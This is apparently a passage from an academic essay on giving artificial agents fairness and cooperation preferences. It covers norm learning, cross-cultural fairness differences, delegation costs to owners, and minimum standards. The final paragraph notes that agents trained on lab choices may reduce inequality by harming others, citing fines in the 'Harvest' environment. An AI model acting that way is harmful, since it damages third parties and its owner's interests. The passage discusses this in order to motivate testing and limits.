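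An agent that copies what people approve of, instead of what they do, avoids some of the problem. But people can approve of bad norms, or go along with norms that most of them privately dislike. An agent that learns from sanctions would learn these norms too, and if it joined in the punishment it would make them harder to change. Hadfield argues that communities should be able to revise their rules through open institutions, and that machines should not take this power from them. This is persuasive where such institutions work, but where they exclude some of the people they govern, a designer needs a standard of right and wrong that does not come from the local norm.

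Norms also differ between groups. In the 60-country study described earlier, most Indians but few Norwegians accepted inequality that came from luck, so any fixed fairness rule will look wrong to many people. Learning local norms helps when everyone affected belongs to the same community, but it does not settle what an agent should do when a Norwegian buyer's agent bargains with an Indian seller's. Chen and colleagues would let regulators set different requirements for different tasks, so both sides would at least know in advance which rule applies.

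A human dictator who gives away half her money bears the cost herself, but when an artificial agent does the same, its owner bears the cost. In the running dilemma, an agent with a β above 0.4 returns cooperation, which earns its owner 3 dollars instead of the 5 she would have received if it had defected. If she does not mind being ahead, the agent has simply cost her 2 dollars. One reply is that delegation does not remove a person's obligations, so if she ought to cooperate when she plays herself, she ought to cooperate through an agent. The British raters preferred that a delegate split the money equally, which fits this view.

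If each owner decides how much her agent should sacrifice for others, and other people cannot see her choice, she faces the prisoner's dilemma again when choosing the agent, since a defecting agent earns her more whatever the others have chosen. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives and wanted others to buy them, but preferred for themselves a car that protected its passengers. A minimum standard that binds every owner can solve this problem, and owners could still choose to be more generous than it requires.

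Finally, a function that fits laboratory choices may fail elsewhere. A student in an ultimatum game can only accept or reject, but an agent in a market or a shared fishery can reduce inequality in many ways, including by making everyone else poorer. The fines in Harvest show how damaging this can be. Testing an agent in conditions close to its real task can reveal such failures, and limiting what it may do to others can reduce the harm from failures the tests miss.
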